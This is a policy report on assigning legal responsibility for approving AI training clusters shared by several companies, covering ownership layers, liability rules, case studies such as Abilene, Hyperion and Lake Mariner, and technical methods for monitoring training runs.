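# Who should be legally responsible for approving AI training clusters run by several companies

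## The parties to a shared AI cluster and what an approval would cover

An AI training cluster is a set of specialised chips used to produce AI models and networked closely enough to work on one computing job. Several companies often share a cluster. One may own the building and another the chips, while a third runs the machines and a fourth decides what to train on them. Sometimes the chips are in more than one building, with different companies at each.

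Governments already regulate parts of this arrangement, such as the export of the chips, the exhaust from the generators and the connection to the electricity grid. A government that wanted to approve the cluster as a whole would have to decide which of the companies should apply, which should sign the application and which should be responsible for what happens afterwards. As of December 2026, no country appears to require approval of a cluster because it trains AI. But existing permits require a choice among the same companies, and some legislators want controls that go further.

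### From chip to cluster

Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model performs well. At each step, every chip works on a portion of the job, and then the chips exchange results. A large run repeats this for weeks or months. Because the chips exchange results constantly, they need a fast network between them.

In an AI cluster, a chip such as Nvidia's H100 usually sits in a server with seven others, along with ordinary processors, memory and network cards. The servers stand in racks, cables and switches connect the racks, and a data centre provides the building, electricity and cooling.

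One data centre can hold several clusters for different customers, and one cluster can extend over several data centres. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses "cluster" for any amount of computing power that can be viewed as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. It notes that AI clusters are typically in one place because communication over distance makes the work less efficient.

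A cluster is awkward to define in a permit because, unlike a building with a fixed address, it depends on how somebody has configured the network. Where the fibre is already in the ground, two clusters can become one without any new equipment at either site. A permit for the data centre and a permit for the cluster would therefore cover different things, and different companies would be the natural applicants.

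### Who can hold each layer

The site owner owns or leases out the land, the building and the power equipment. Electricity arrives at a point of connection, the term for any place where a site joins the grid, an outside network or another site. The electric utility has no stake in the cluster, but it can refuse to supply the site with power.

The chip owner holds title to the chips and servers. It is often a financing company that investors set up for one project. The company borrows money to buy the chips, leases them out and repays its lenders from the rent. It may have no engineers. The cluster operator runs the machines day to day, which includes replacing failed parts and giving customers access. The developer decides what to train and controls the resulting model. Lawyers and engineers call the computing job the workload.

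The network switches and cables inside a building usually belong to whoever owns the servers, but the fibre between buildings may belong to a telecoms carrier that has no other connection with the project.

In practice, different companies can control a data centre and the chips inside it. Malaysia's trade minister acknowledged in November 2026 that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported AI chips legally and then shipped them abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*. An approval that covered only the buildings would not have covered those shipments. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) cites an analyst who said that colocation operators, which rent out space and power for other companies' machines, may have little idea who ultimately uses the computing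 capacity.

### An example with two sites

A hypothetical cluster spans two sites. At Site A, a site owner provides the building and power, a financing company owns 60,000 H100 chips, and a cluster operator runs them. At Site B, a second operator owns and runs another 60,000 H100s. A fast fibre link joins the sites, and one developer trains one model across both.

| Layer | Site A | Site B |
| --- | --- | --- |
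| Land, building, power equipment | Site owner | Second operator, as owner or tenant |
| Chips and servers | Financing company | Second operator |
| Daily operation | Cluster operator | Second operator |
| Workload and resulting model | Developer | The same developer |

With eight chips to a server, each site has 7,500 servers. Tom's Hardware lists the standard server version of the H100 at 700 watts, so the chips could draw 42 megawatts at each site and 84 megawatts across the cluster. These figures exclude the servers' other components, the network and the cooling, and chips do not always draw their rated power.

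Suppose a law required approval for any cluster of more than 100,000 chips (this number is invented too). Neither site reaches that threshold alone, but the cluster passes it as soon as the developer starts a job across the fibre link. The operator at Site A could truthfully say that its 60,000 chips need no approval, and the second operator could say the same of its own. The developer knows about both halves but owns none of the equipment. If the law instead required approval of each large data centre, the site owner at A and the second operator at B could each file a complete application without mentioning the other company or a model.

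Assigning responsibility is difficult largely because the company that knows the most about the whole training job has the weakest claim to the hardware, while the hardware's owners may have no say in what it is used to train.

### Approval, registration, reporting and certification

An approval is any official permission, licence or certificate that a company must obtain from an authority before it may build, connect or use a cluster. The authority can refuse the approval or grant it subject to conditions.

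Registration puts the cluster and the companies behind it on an official list. Reporting means giving the authority information, either at intervals or after an event such as an accident. Neither requires the authority to make a decision, although a company that fails to register or report may be fined. However, registration amounts to approval if the registrar may reject an entry and nobody may run an unlisted cluster.

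All of these depend on somebody filling in a form truthfully, and so far the authority has little to check it against. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which reviews regulation based on computing thresholds, found that such regulation relied on figures companies reported about themselves, and that no jurisdiction it examined had an independent technical way to verify them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues write that inspectors would need to confirm both that the declared uses of AI chips were what the company claimed and that nobody was running undeclared ones. Who signs the form matters, even if the form is short, because in the two-site example a declaration from Site A alone could be entirely accurate and still leave out half the cluster.

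A private certificate comes from an auditor or standards body rather than an authority. A cluster operator might obtain one to show customers that it meets an information security standard. The certificate does not itself give legal permission for anything, and going without one breaks no law, though lenders, insurers or customers may insist on it. Legislators can also require private checks. The Illinois law that the governor signed in July 2026 will require large AI developers to undergo independent audits every year, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. The auditor's report is still not a licence to train.

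### Applying, complying and paying

Debates about responsibility often fail to distinguish who applies for an approval, who must comply with its conditions, and who pays if something goes wrong. The distinction matters little for a factory with a single owner, where the same company usually does all three, but it matters much more for a shared cluster, where different companies may do each.

In the example, the developer might file the application because it knows the whole job. A condition about locking the server halls would have little effect unless it bound the two operators, who hold the keys. A fine for running without approval might fall on the developer and both operators. Each of these three choices can be made separately. The term "responsible party" means the person the law requires both to obtain an approval and to answer for breaches of it. It leaves open whether other companies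 have their own duties and who ultimately bears the cost.

Contracts can change which company bears the cost of a penalty. The operator at Site A might pay a fine and then recover the money from the developer under an indemnity, a promise to reimburse. The authority can normally still pursue the operator despite that agreement. Companies that have broken no rule can also lose money. A bank, for example, could suffer a loss over a missing licence that it had no duty to obtain. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026), a law firm's note on American chip licences, warns lenders that licensing constraints can affect project delivery, customer revenue and the value of their collateral.

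When several companies owe the same obligation, the law needs a rule for dividing it. Suppose an authority fines the developer and the two operators $30 million, a third each. Under several liability, each owes only its $10 million, so if the operator at Site A is bankrupt, the authority collects $20 million. Under joint and several liability, the authority can demand the full $30 million from any one of them, most likely the richest. If the developer pays, it can usually claim back $10 million from each operator, but it bears the loss from the bankrupt one. Joint and several liability therefore moves the risk of an insolvent partner from the public to the other partners. This matters a lot when one company that might be held responsible is a financing company whose only substantial assets are chips already pledged to lenders.

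An authority may be able to collect a whole fine from the operator at Site A, but it cannot get that operator to switch off Site B. If the operators were jointly and severally liable for a duty to stop the run, each would be responsible for stopping all of it but able to stop only the part at its own site. This liability might still be worth having, because it would give the companies a reason to agree beforehand, in their contracts, who can stop which parts of the run.

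A lead applicant is one party chosen to apply and deal with the authority on behalf of several. Liability is a separate question, since the lead may do little more than handle the group's correspondence, or the law may also make it liable for the whole group. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于组织开展国家算力互联互通行业节点建设的通知* (2026), a call for organisations to build nodes in China's national network for sharing computing power, allows a roughly similar joint application. Organisations may apply alone or as a consortium, and the application must name both the builder and the operator of the node. The notice invites organisations into a public scheme and does not approve training clusters, but it shows an authority accepting a joint application while keeping the builder and the operator distinct.

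### Does any country approve clusters because they train AI?

As of December 2026, it appears that no jurisdiction requires approval for a computing cluster because it trains AI. This is an inference from what the most active jurisdictions have enacted and proposed, and a less prominent country could have such a requirement. Clusters do need many approvals for other reasons. For example, a hall of H100s would need the same permit for its diesel generators whether it trained a language model or rendered films.

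The US laws closest to a cluster approval regulate models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frameworks for the most capable AI systems, finds that the California and New York laws put duties only on developers. California's is in force, and New York's takes effect at the start of 2027. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have bound the companies that supply computing power, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. A federal order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government access to models before release. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, noted the following month that it was still unclear whether the scheme was truly voluntary. Even if it were compulsory, the review would come after the cluster had done most of the training.

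Several bills in Congress would go further, though none is law. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's work on a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The Secretary could stop work already under way, but companies would not need permission to start. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* proposes pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a process for reviewing models. This comes closer to prior approval, but their summary does not say who would apply. The AI Data Center Moratorium Act would halt the building of AI data centres, and the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* presents it as a safety measure. These proposals apply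 to the developer, the model or the building, and none directly covers the cluster as a unit.

The closest rule in force is an export control, a set of licence requirements that the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says they are meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions on American chips. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reports that the requirement applies when remote access is used to train models for companies from China and other listed countries. Because it depends on the customer's nationality, the same run for a French developer with French customers would not need this licence. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that the rule counts linked data centres together,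 including those linked digitally, so it could treat Sites A and B as one. If a data centre later begins to serve the listed companies, Dechert writes, its "owner or operator" must obtain the licence. At Site A, the owner and operator are different companies, and a third company owns the chips.

The European Union's AI Act, like the American state laws, regulates models rather than the clusters that produce them. According to Wang and Sun's *工业和信息化部:全面开展算力态势感知自动化监测工作* (2026), China's industry ministry has ordered automated monitoring of computing resources in all 31 provinces and at major computing companies by the end of 2026, but this monitoring is not an approval requirement. Trivium China's *MIIT rumored to rein in local data center builds* (2026) reports rumours of guidance restricting the types of data centre that local governments may build. Such guidance would control construction,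 and nothing in the rumours ties it to training.

Malaysia has approved 117 data centre projects, though it is less clear whether it considered intended AI use in those decisions. Its new plans would have companies that want to build disclose the operators, the locations and the number of chips they are bringing in, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The government expects to put a data centre bill to parliament in 2027.

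Australia comes closest to attaching conditions to a cluster because of its workload. Its federal government plans to legislate in early 2027, with mandatory standards for large data centres and conditions "associated with delivering AI training". *Nine governments, one rulebook* (Mansour, Webb and colleagues, 2026) says that this phrase is unclear and may take the framework beyond physical infrastructure. If it means training models, Australia could become the first country to set workload-based conditions. But the governments also agreed to support "skills and training opportunities", so the phrase may only mean teaching people to use AI.

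## How ownership and control are divided in actual projects

Real projects involve more companies than the two-site example, and each company is harder to assign to a single role. At OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, nearly every layer has a different holder. At Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, Meta controls almost everything but owns only a fifth of the site. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rents chips from a financing company and will run them in other companies' buildings.

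### Abilene

Abilene is the best-known site of Stargate, the $500 billion infrastructure plan that OpenAI announced with SoftBank, Oracle and the investor MGX. Lancium's part was to find the land and provide the power infrastructure (Robb, 2025, *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*). Crusoe, a cloud start-up, constructs the buildings. According to a press report that Siegler quotes, Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own the site, and Oracle agreed to lease it for 15 years.

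Oracle also buys the chips, which cost about $40 billion according to TechSpot. It operates the site and rents the computing power to OpenAI, according to Sacra's *Unmentioned Stargate partner*. The site is now running. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a directory entry from November 2026, lists Oracle as the chip owner and OpenAI as the user, and estimates that the capacity is equivalent to roughly a million H100s.

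A project's name is a poor guide to who owns and controls it. In 2025 the Stargate joint venture had put no money into the Abilene site, according to the report that Siegler quotes, and heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* also says the construction is outside the venture. An authority that issued its approval to "Stargate" would have named a company that had not invested in the site.

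Who owns the land is less clear. Heise online describes the first data centre as part of a Lancium campus, which would fit with Crusoe and Blue Owl owning the buildings but renting the land. The lenders' rights are also unclear. JPMorgan lent $9.6 billion, and a bank lending that much would normally want the right to take over the project after a default, but neither the loan agreement nor Oracle's lease appears to be public.

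### Hyperion

Funds managed by Blue Owl own 80% of the joint venture that holds the Hyperion campus, and Meta owns the other 20%. Each partner is paying its share of the roughly $27 billion cost of the buildings and the long-lived power, cooling and connectivity equipment, according to Bloomberg's *Meta, Blue Owl Confirm JV for Hyperion Data Center* (2025). That list does not include chips, so Meta presumably buys them itself or leases them from someone else.

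Meta manages the construction and the property, and it will rent the whole campus once the buildings are finished. Fortune's *Meta's $27 billion bet turns AI compute into Wall Street's hottest new* (2025) also describes Meta as the operator. The majority owner therefore has little to do with running the site day to day. If the law made the site owner responsible, the joint venture would sign the application, but Meta's staff would probably have to write it.

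Meta initially committed to only four years as tenant, with options to extend. To compensate investors for the short term, it gave the joint venture a residual value guarantee, a promise to cover part of the loss if the campus is worth too little when Meta leaves. The guarantee is capped and covers the first 16 years. Meta is free to leave, though doing so could be expensive, and the joint venture would then need a new manager as well as a new tenant.

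Published accounts differ on who borrowed the money. Fortune reports that the joint venture issued the bonds under the name Beignet. *GPU infrastructure* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, quotes a finance partner who says that a separate company created by Blue Owl issued them, not Meta or the joint venture. The lawyer's version is more specific and probably right. The partners announced these terms in October 2025, when construction was well under way.

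### Anthropic's leased chips and the Lake Mariner site

In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, together with several banks, agreed to finance more than a gigawatt of computing equipment for Anthropic. The equipment consists of racks of TPUs, AI chips that Google developed with the chip designer Broadcom. An Apollo unit set up a company to buy the racks, Quartz (2026) reported. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), the company, AI XPV Platform, borrows up to $34.5 billion in about 16 stages as the racks arrive. It owns the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The first racks were being installed by August 2026.

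Neither side can cancel Anthropic's Broadcom-related leases unless there is a default, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. Broadcom then covers what the senior lenders are still owed, up to $29 billion. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, found that figure in Broadcom's quarterly report.

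In October, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley announced a second deal, with $63 billion for another new company that will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. Deliveries begin in 2027. Anthropic will then use chips from at least two financing companies, backed by different groups of lenders.

Epoch AI identifies five sites where a project company owns the data centre that houses the racks and rents it to Fluidstack, a cloud company that supplies Anthropic. The best documented is Lake Mariner in upstate New York, because the listed company behind it, TeraWulf, filed one of the contracts with the US securities regulator.

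TeraWulf's *Form of Recognition Agreement* (2025) sets out the chain of leases. Somerset Operating Company owns about 621 acres and leases 43.5 of them to Terawulf Brookings. Brookings sublets the land to Akela Data, a TeraWulf subsidiary that owns the building, and Akela rents space in it to Fluidstack. Anthropic is Fluidstack's customer, and AI XPV probably owns the racks, so the chain from landowner to model developer includes six companies.

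Google is a party to the agreement because it guarantees part of what Fluidstack owes. Akela cannot end Fluidstack's lease over a default without first notifying Google, which may pay the rent or fix the default itself. Fluidstack has similar protection if Akela fell behind on payments to Brookings, because Fluidstack could make those payments itself.

| | Abilene | Hyperion | Anthropic's TPUs at Lake Mariner |
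| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Site owner | Crusoe and Blue Owl; Lancium provided land and power infrastructure | Joint venture: Blue Owl funds 80%, Meta 20% | Somerset (land), Akela (building) |
| Chip owner | Oracle | Not published; probably Meta | Probably AI XPV Platform |
| Cluster operator | Oracle | Meta | Fluidstack, perhaps with Anthropic |
| Who chooses the workload | OpenAI, as the named user | Meta | Anthropic |
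| Who can end access | Terms not published | Meta can leave at the end of a lease term; the joint venture's rights are not published | Akela, if Fluidstack defaults and Google does not step in; the chip lease can also end on default |
| Who can shut off power | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Who can step in after a default | Terms not published | Terms not published | Google for the building, Broadcom for the chips |
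| Latest known state | Operating, November 2026 | Under construction, October 2025 | Anthropic's first racks going in by August 2026; buildings due during 2026 |

For Lake Mariner, the recognition agreement covers rent, possession and the removal of equipment. It has no clause on who may cut the electricity during a training run. If the companies have agreed on one, it is probably in the lease between Akela and Fluidstack, which TeraWulf did not publish. The table therefore mostly shows who can take over a contract, with less information on who can stop the machines.

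### Why companies divide the layers

The main reason for this structure is financing. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. It could not have bought the equipment out of income, and lenders had little history on which to judge it. With the racks, the lease and the debt in one company, lenders knew exactly what they could claim, and Broadcom could guarantee a defined amount without buying anything. The guarantee also lowered the interest rate. Epoch AI reports a rate of 5.75% on the largest guaranteed portion of the debt and 8.5% on the portion without a guarantee, although part of that gap reflects the order in which lenders are repaid.

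This financing method is spreading. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Represents Apollo in US$35 Billion Capital Solution for Broadcom AI XPV* (2026) describes the June deal as the first on a platform meant to supply over 20 gigawatts to leading AI developers through 2028. An approval system that treated the financing company as a rare exception would soon have to apply that exception to a large share of new chips.

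Accounting also matters, particularly for a rich company like Meta. According to Clifford Chance, Hyperion's structure kept the campus off Meta's balance sheet and let Meta treat its rent as an ordinary operating lease. The short initial term, which makes Meta's position at Hyperion less permanent, helped make this possible.

According to a Clifford Chance partner, moving a data centre from one subsidiary to another can trigger tax and regulatory problems, so American owners try to leave it where it is and rearrange the ownership and financing around it. The company named on a permit might therefore stay the same for years while its shareholders, lenders and customers all change.

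Anthropic and Fluidstack can also add capacity faster by renting from several site companies at once. Sites with a large grid connection, permits and a builder ready to start are scarce, and different companies already hold the good ones. The five sites total about 1.43 gigawatts, including 378 megawatts at Lake Mariner. Under this arrangement, the site companies obtain the first permits, sometimes before anyone knows which developer will use the building. An approval that had to name the developer could not be issued at that stage. Clifford Chance reports that lenders in Western Europe increasingly finance land that has power but no customer.

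None of these reasons requires an intention to avoid regulation.

### How the holders change

Lake Mariner is the clearest example of how a default could change who holds the lease. Suppose Fluidstack became insolvent in the third year of its lease, with the building full of working machines. Akela would notify Google, which would have 30 days to respond. Google would have to take over the lease, because it can pay a fee to leave only after six years or if the installed equipment can draw less than half of an agreed amount of power.

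If Google did not reply, the agreement would treat it as having chosen to take over. The three companies would then have 15 days to sign a novation, a contract that replaces one party with another. If they did not sign, the agreement would treat them as having done so. Google could therefore become the tenant about 45 days after Akela's notice without anyone signing a new document. An approval in Fluidstack's name would then be out of date, and the authority might not know that the tenant had changed.

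Anthropic's workload might continue through a change of tenant, because Google would have to offer Fluidstack's largest customers, those needing at least 200 megawatts, up to a year of continued access on reasonable terms. The offer also extends to the equipment's owner, if that is not the customer, so the drafters evidently expected that a third company might own the machines. An approval based on the workload could remain accurate for months after one based on the tenant became outdated.

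If the tenant defaulted later and Google chose to pay the fee, the lease would end and Google would receive a share of Akela, the landlord. The size of that share would depend on how the fee compared with the total cost of developing the site.

The chips can change hands separately from the building. If Anthropic stopped paying AI XPV, Broadcom might take over the lease of racks in a hall that Fluidstack still rented. TPUs suit fewer customers than Nvidia's chips do, which an analyst at the ratings agency KBRA described as a risk in leasing them again, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. The next user would therefore probably come from a small group. A default could also spread from one contract to others. According to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, Anthropic warned investors that some defaults would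 make a substantial part of its lease obligations due at once.

Roles also change when no party has defaulted. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic capacity at its COLOSSUS and COLOSSUS II sites, while SpaceX was training its Grok 5 model at the second (SpaceX prospectus, quoted in Willison 2026). The price was then $1.25 billion a month. By Anthropic's filing in October, it was about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Once the initial periods end in January and March 2027, either side can leave on 90 days' notice. Two competing developers therefore share a site, and its division between them can change faster than most permit offices process an amendment.

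A developer can also take over a role that another company used to fill for it, such as leasing the site. At Lake Mariner in New York, Anthropic is a customer of Fluidstack, which is TeraWulf's tenant. In Kentucky, Anthropic is the tenant, under a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts that Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* found in a July 2026 TeraWulf filing. A rule that made the tenant responsible would therefore apply to Fluidstack in New York and to Anthropic in Kentucky, even though Anthropic and TeraWulf are involved at both sites. Anthropic told investors that it was moving from relying only on cloud services towards dedicated data centres and chips that it leases directly, so the Kentucky arrangement may become more common.

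Changes inside a corporate group are the hardest for an outsider to notice. BTW Media followed one German company, Northern Data Software GmbH, through its group's annual reports. In 2021 the group described it as responsible for developing software and selling computing power. By the 2025 report it provided central services to its affiliates, while an Irish company sold the cloud service and a Norwegian one managed the Norwegian sites. An outside firm, Gcore, supplied much of the software that allocates the machines. A new owner has since bought the whole group. An approval issued in 2021 to the German company as cluster operator would now name a company that still exists but no longer does that job.

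### What published contracts leave out

TeraWulf filed the recognition agreement without the attached lease, the schedule of termination fees or the form of the novation. In the filed copy, the amount of power that determines whether Google may withdraw is blank. Readers can therefore work out when Google would have to become the tenant, but not most of what it would then owe or how soon it could leave.

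The list of possible successors is also incomplete. TeraWulf's *Form 8-K* (2025), the notice that accompanied the contract, mentions two further agreements with "certain providers" of property for the site. Those providers can also remedy Fluidstack's defaults and sometimes take over its leases. One of them may later hold the building, but TeraWulf did not name them, so nobody outside the deal can tell which company that would be.

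Companies often leave customers' names out of their disclosures. Cape Fear Advisors noticed that Broadcom named Anthropic when it announced the computing capacity but wrote only "a customer" when it disclosed the guarantee. CoreWeave, a large cloud company, calls its biggest customer "Customer A" in filings. Disclosures can also omit figures. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reported that Anthropic's first public prospectus left out the total of its computing commitments. A later version gave the total as $895.4 billion.

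Companies can leave these gaps without breaking the disclosure rules, because securities law requires them to disclose what matters to their own investors, and that depends on the company's size. Cape Fear Advisors gives the example of Google, which can include a stake of roughly 14% in Anthropic in a larger total without naming it, while a small fund has to name Anthropic over a holding of $100 million. This is nearly the opposite of what an authority needs to find out who controls a cluster, since the largest companies have the most room to leave a name out.

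An authority could obtain information that investors cannot see. The parties to the Lake Mariner agreement promised to keep even its existence confidential, except where a law or regulation requires disclosure. A company making such a disclosure must first warn the others, if the law allows, and may reveal only what the law requires. The authority would therefore have to ask specifically for the lease, the takeover rights and the names of everyone who holds them.

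## What each party can observe and stop

An authority that obtained every lease and takeover agreement would know each party's rights, but not whether a company could carry out its legal duties. A company responsible for a training run needs a way to find out what the run involves and a way to stop it, and the parties to a shared cluster differ widely in their ability to do either.

### What power and cooling reveal to a site owner

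Site owners measure electricity because they have to buy it or charge for it, and they can estimate roughly how many chips are busy from the total. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites tests in which H100 servers peaked at 8.4 kilowatts during training, 18% below the manufacturer's rating. At that level, the 7,500 servers at Site A in the earlier example would draw 63 megawatts before cooling. A site owner who saw roughly that figure for weeks could conclude that most of the 60,000 chips were heavily used. Nearly all the electricity turns into heat, so cooling data provides mostly the same information, but later.

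How the load varies is more informative. During training, the chips calculate and then exchange results about once a second, and they draw roughly 30% less power during the exchange. Because they do this together, the whole building's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, has no such rhythm because the mix of requests keeps changing.

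*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter on the site's power supply could detect this rhythm. The software tracks the rhythm as it speeds up and slows down, which happens in real runs because every chip has to wait for the slowest one. From five minutes of readings, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter had to take at least two readings a second, so a billing meter that records consumption every 15 minutes would not work.

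These results come from simulated data, and the researchers had no measurements from a real site to check their model of inference. The software also detects any steady rhythm, so some kinds of batch inference could trigger it. Measures that protect the grid may also weaken the signal. For example, Microsoft's newest AI sites use on-site energy storage to even out their demand, according to Converge Digest's *Microsoft details network silicon and data center architecture*.

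Power is a much poorer guide to the amount of computing. The energy that a chip uses for each operation depends on its voltage, the data and the number format, and a meter on the supply cannot measure any of these. Kimpson, Baker and Graham's *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) puts the worst-case uncertainty for Nvidia's A100 chips at 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. Even with a perfect meter, an inspector might therefore be unable to rule out an undeclared job as large as the machine's entire declared capacity. The paper's figure falls to 0.059 only if it assumes that an inspector can re-run the declared work and observe the chips' operating conditions. A landlord normally has no such access, so it could not certify that a tenant had stayed below a computing threshold.

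The chip owner may know even less. If it is a financing company, it knows how many chips it bought and whether it receives the rent. It can calculate the most computing the chips could have done in a given period, but it has no direct evidence of what they did.

### What the cluster operator can infer

Cluster operators collect far more data, mostly to send bills and find faults. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which proposes using cloud companies as regulatory intermediaries, draws on providers' privacy policies and interviews with six providers to describe this data. Operators already knew who the customer was, what hardware it had rented and for how long, how much power the machines used and how much data passed between servers. Some also tracked how busy each chip was. Operators did not, by design, look at customers' code or data.

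Heim and colleagues argued that a cloud provider can probably observe enough to tell large-scale training from inference. A customer that rents tens of thousands of chips on a fast network is likely to be training. During the run, the chips stay almost constantly busy, the servers exchange data in regular patterns, and little traffic goes to the internet. The evidence was fairly limited in 2024, though. One classifier they cited was 95% accurate, but it distinguished between ten model architectures, not between training and inference. Researchers had also run most of the test jobs themselves on a few types of hardware. Heim and colleagues thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer.

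To estimate the amount of computing, the operator multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they actually reach, and the time. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision usual for training. If the 60,000 chips at Site A ran for 90 days at 34% of peak, the operator would calculate:

60,000 × 10^15 × 0.34 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 operations

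Heim and colleagues gave the same chip count, period and utilisation as an example of what a customer would need to reach 10^26 operations, so their chip count looks somewhat high. The operator's total is an upper limit for any one job, since the customer may have run several.

Newer tests give better evidence on how well training can be distinguished from other work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested a classifier that uses nine counters built into Nvidia chips, which record things like temperature, power and memory use. Reading the counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models caused no measurable slowdown, whereas an earlier method based on a debugging tool added at least 1,200% to the running time. The classifier was 98.2% accurate overall, but its accuracy on the hardest disguised jobs ranged from 43% to 87%. It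 wrongly flagged about 3% of the runs that were not training, so an operator with 1,000 such jobs would have about 30 to investigate. The largest tests used eight chips, far fewer than 60,000.

These methods suit an operator monitoring its customer but work less well for an authority checking the operator, because the operator controls the software that passes on the readings. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the chips would have protections against tampering when an authority is checking the operator.

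The operator still cannot see what the model is for. It could not tell a chatbot from a model trained on genetic sequences by looking at counters and bills. Some chips, including the H100, have a secure mode that might let a developer prove a particular fact, such as that it ran a certain safety test, without revealing the model. Nobody had fully validated this in commercial use when Heim and colleagues wrote.

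Only the developer knows the training data, the model's design and its intended use. It also knows which computing jobs are for the same model. A developer might train a model on one operator's chips and refine it on another's, and neither operator could calculate the total computation used. An authority would have to rely on the developer for that total, although it could check parts of it against the operators' records.

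### Recording traffic at the outside link

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a data centre. A device on the data centre's external link would compute hashes of the traffic. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can calculate from the original data but nobody can turn back into it. The auditor would keep the hashes while the operator kept the data. The auditor could then pick a hash and require the operator to send the matching records to a secure facility, which would repeat the computation and check that it produced the same hash.

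The auditor would need to check only a small sample of the records. If 0.1% of them were false, 3,200 random checks would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.999^3200) of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there was. For a cluster of 100,000 chips answering users' requests, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the auditor would store 200 petabytes of hashes a year and the operator 1,260 petabytes of data. Hard drives for the operator's data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The researchers used deliberately wasteful assumptions, so the real cost could be much lower.

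Nobody has built the device yet, so its accuracy has not been measured. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while the cluster in the estimate would send out around 40 gigabytes a second, roughly 8,000 times as much. Cankaya and colleagues expect specialised hardware to close this gap because similar equipment already handles 100 gigabits a second on other networks.

The design suits inference better than training, which is a bigger problem for approving training clusters. A cluster that serves users constantly sends out answers, which an auditor can reproduce. A training run on one site may send out very little until the developer copies the finished model. The device records what leaves the building, and Cankaya and colleagues defer the traffic between chips to later work. The device also holds data briefly before passing it on, and one setting they consider is 10 milliseconds,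 about the delay that 2,000 kilometres of fibre would add. Chatbot users would not notice this delay, but it might slow a training run if the link between Sites A and B ran through the device.

The scheme would also need several companies to cooperate. The site owner would have to help confirm that the building has no other connection to the outside, as the scheme assumes. The cluster operator would have to host the device inside its network, ideally at a point where the traffic is unencrypted. The developer would probably have to supply the model so that the secure facility could repeat the work.

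Much of the other monitoring technology is at a similar stage. Baker and colleagues expect that companies could evade monitoring in or near the chips until research has advanced considerably. They write that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start with little preparation, but that their success would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal those people were. At a shared cluster, an inspector would have to interview the developer's staff, because an operator's engineers might know about only one building.

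### When two sites act as one cluster

Developers already train models across several data centres. Google did so for Gemini 2.5, according to *FoMoE* (2026). Microsoft has linked sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 700 miles apart (GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*). In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager describes them as "a network of sites supporting that one job". Companies do this partly because a single site can rarely get enough electricity. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) also mentions permitting, so the approvals that data centres need today may be encouraging companies to spread out their clusters.

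With ordinary training methods, distance between chips slows training because the chips cannot start the next step until they have finished exchanging results. According to *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training* (2026), slow links between regions can make training take up to 24 times longer, which is why cloud companies usually keep each job in one region. Even links with plenty of capacity have a delay, and *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026) treats this delay as a significant cause of idle chips. The paper simulated up to 8,192 chips in two data centres as much as 1,000 kilometres apart.

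Some companies have responded by building better networks. Converge Digest reports that Microsoft added 120,000 miles of fibre in the United States. *GeoPipe* (2025) used a special optical network to join 64 Huawei chips in three data centres.

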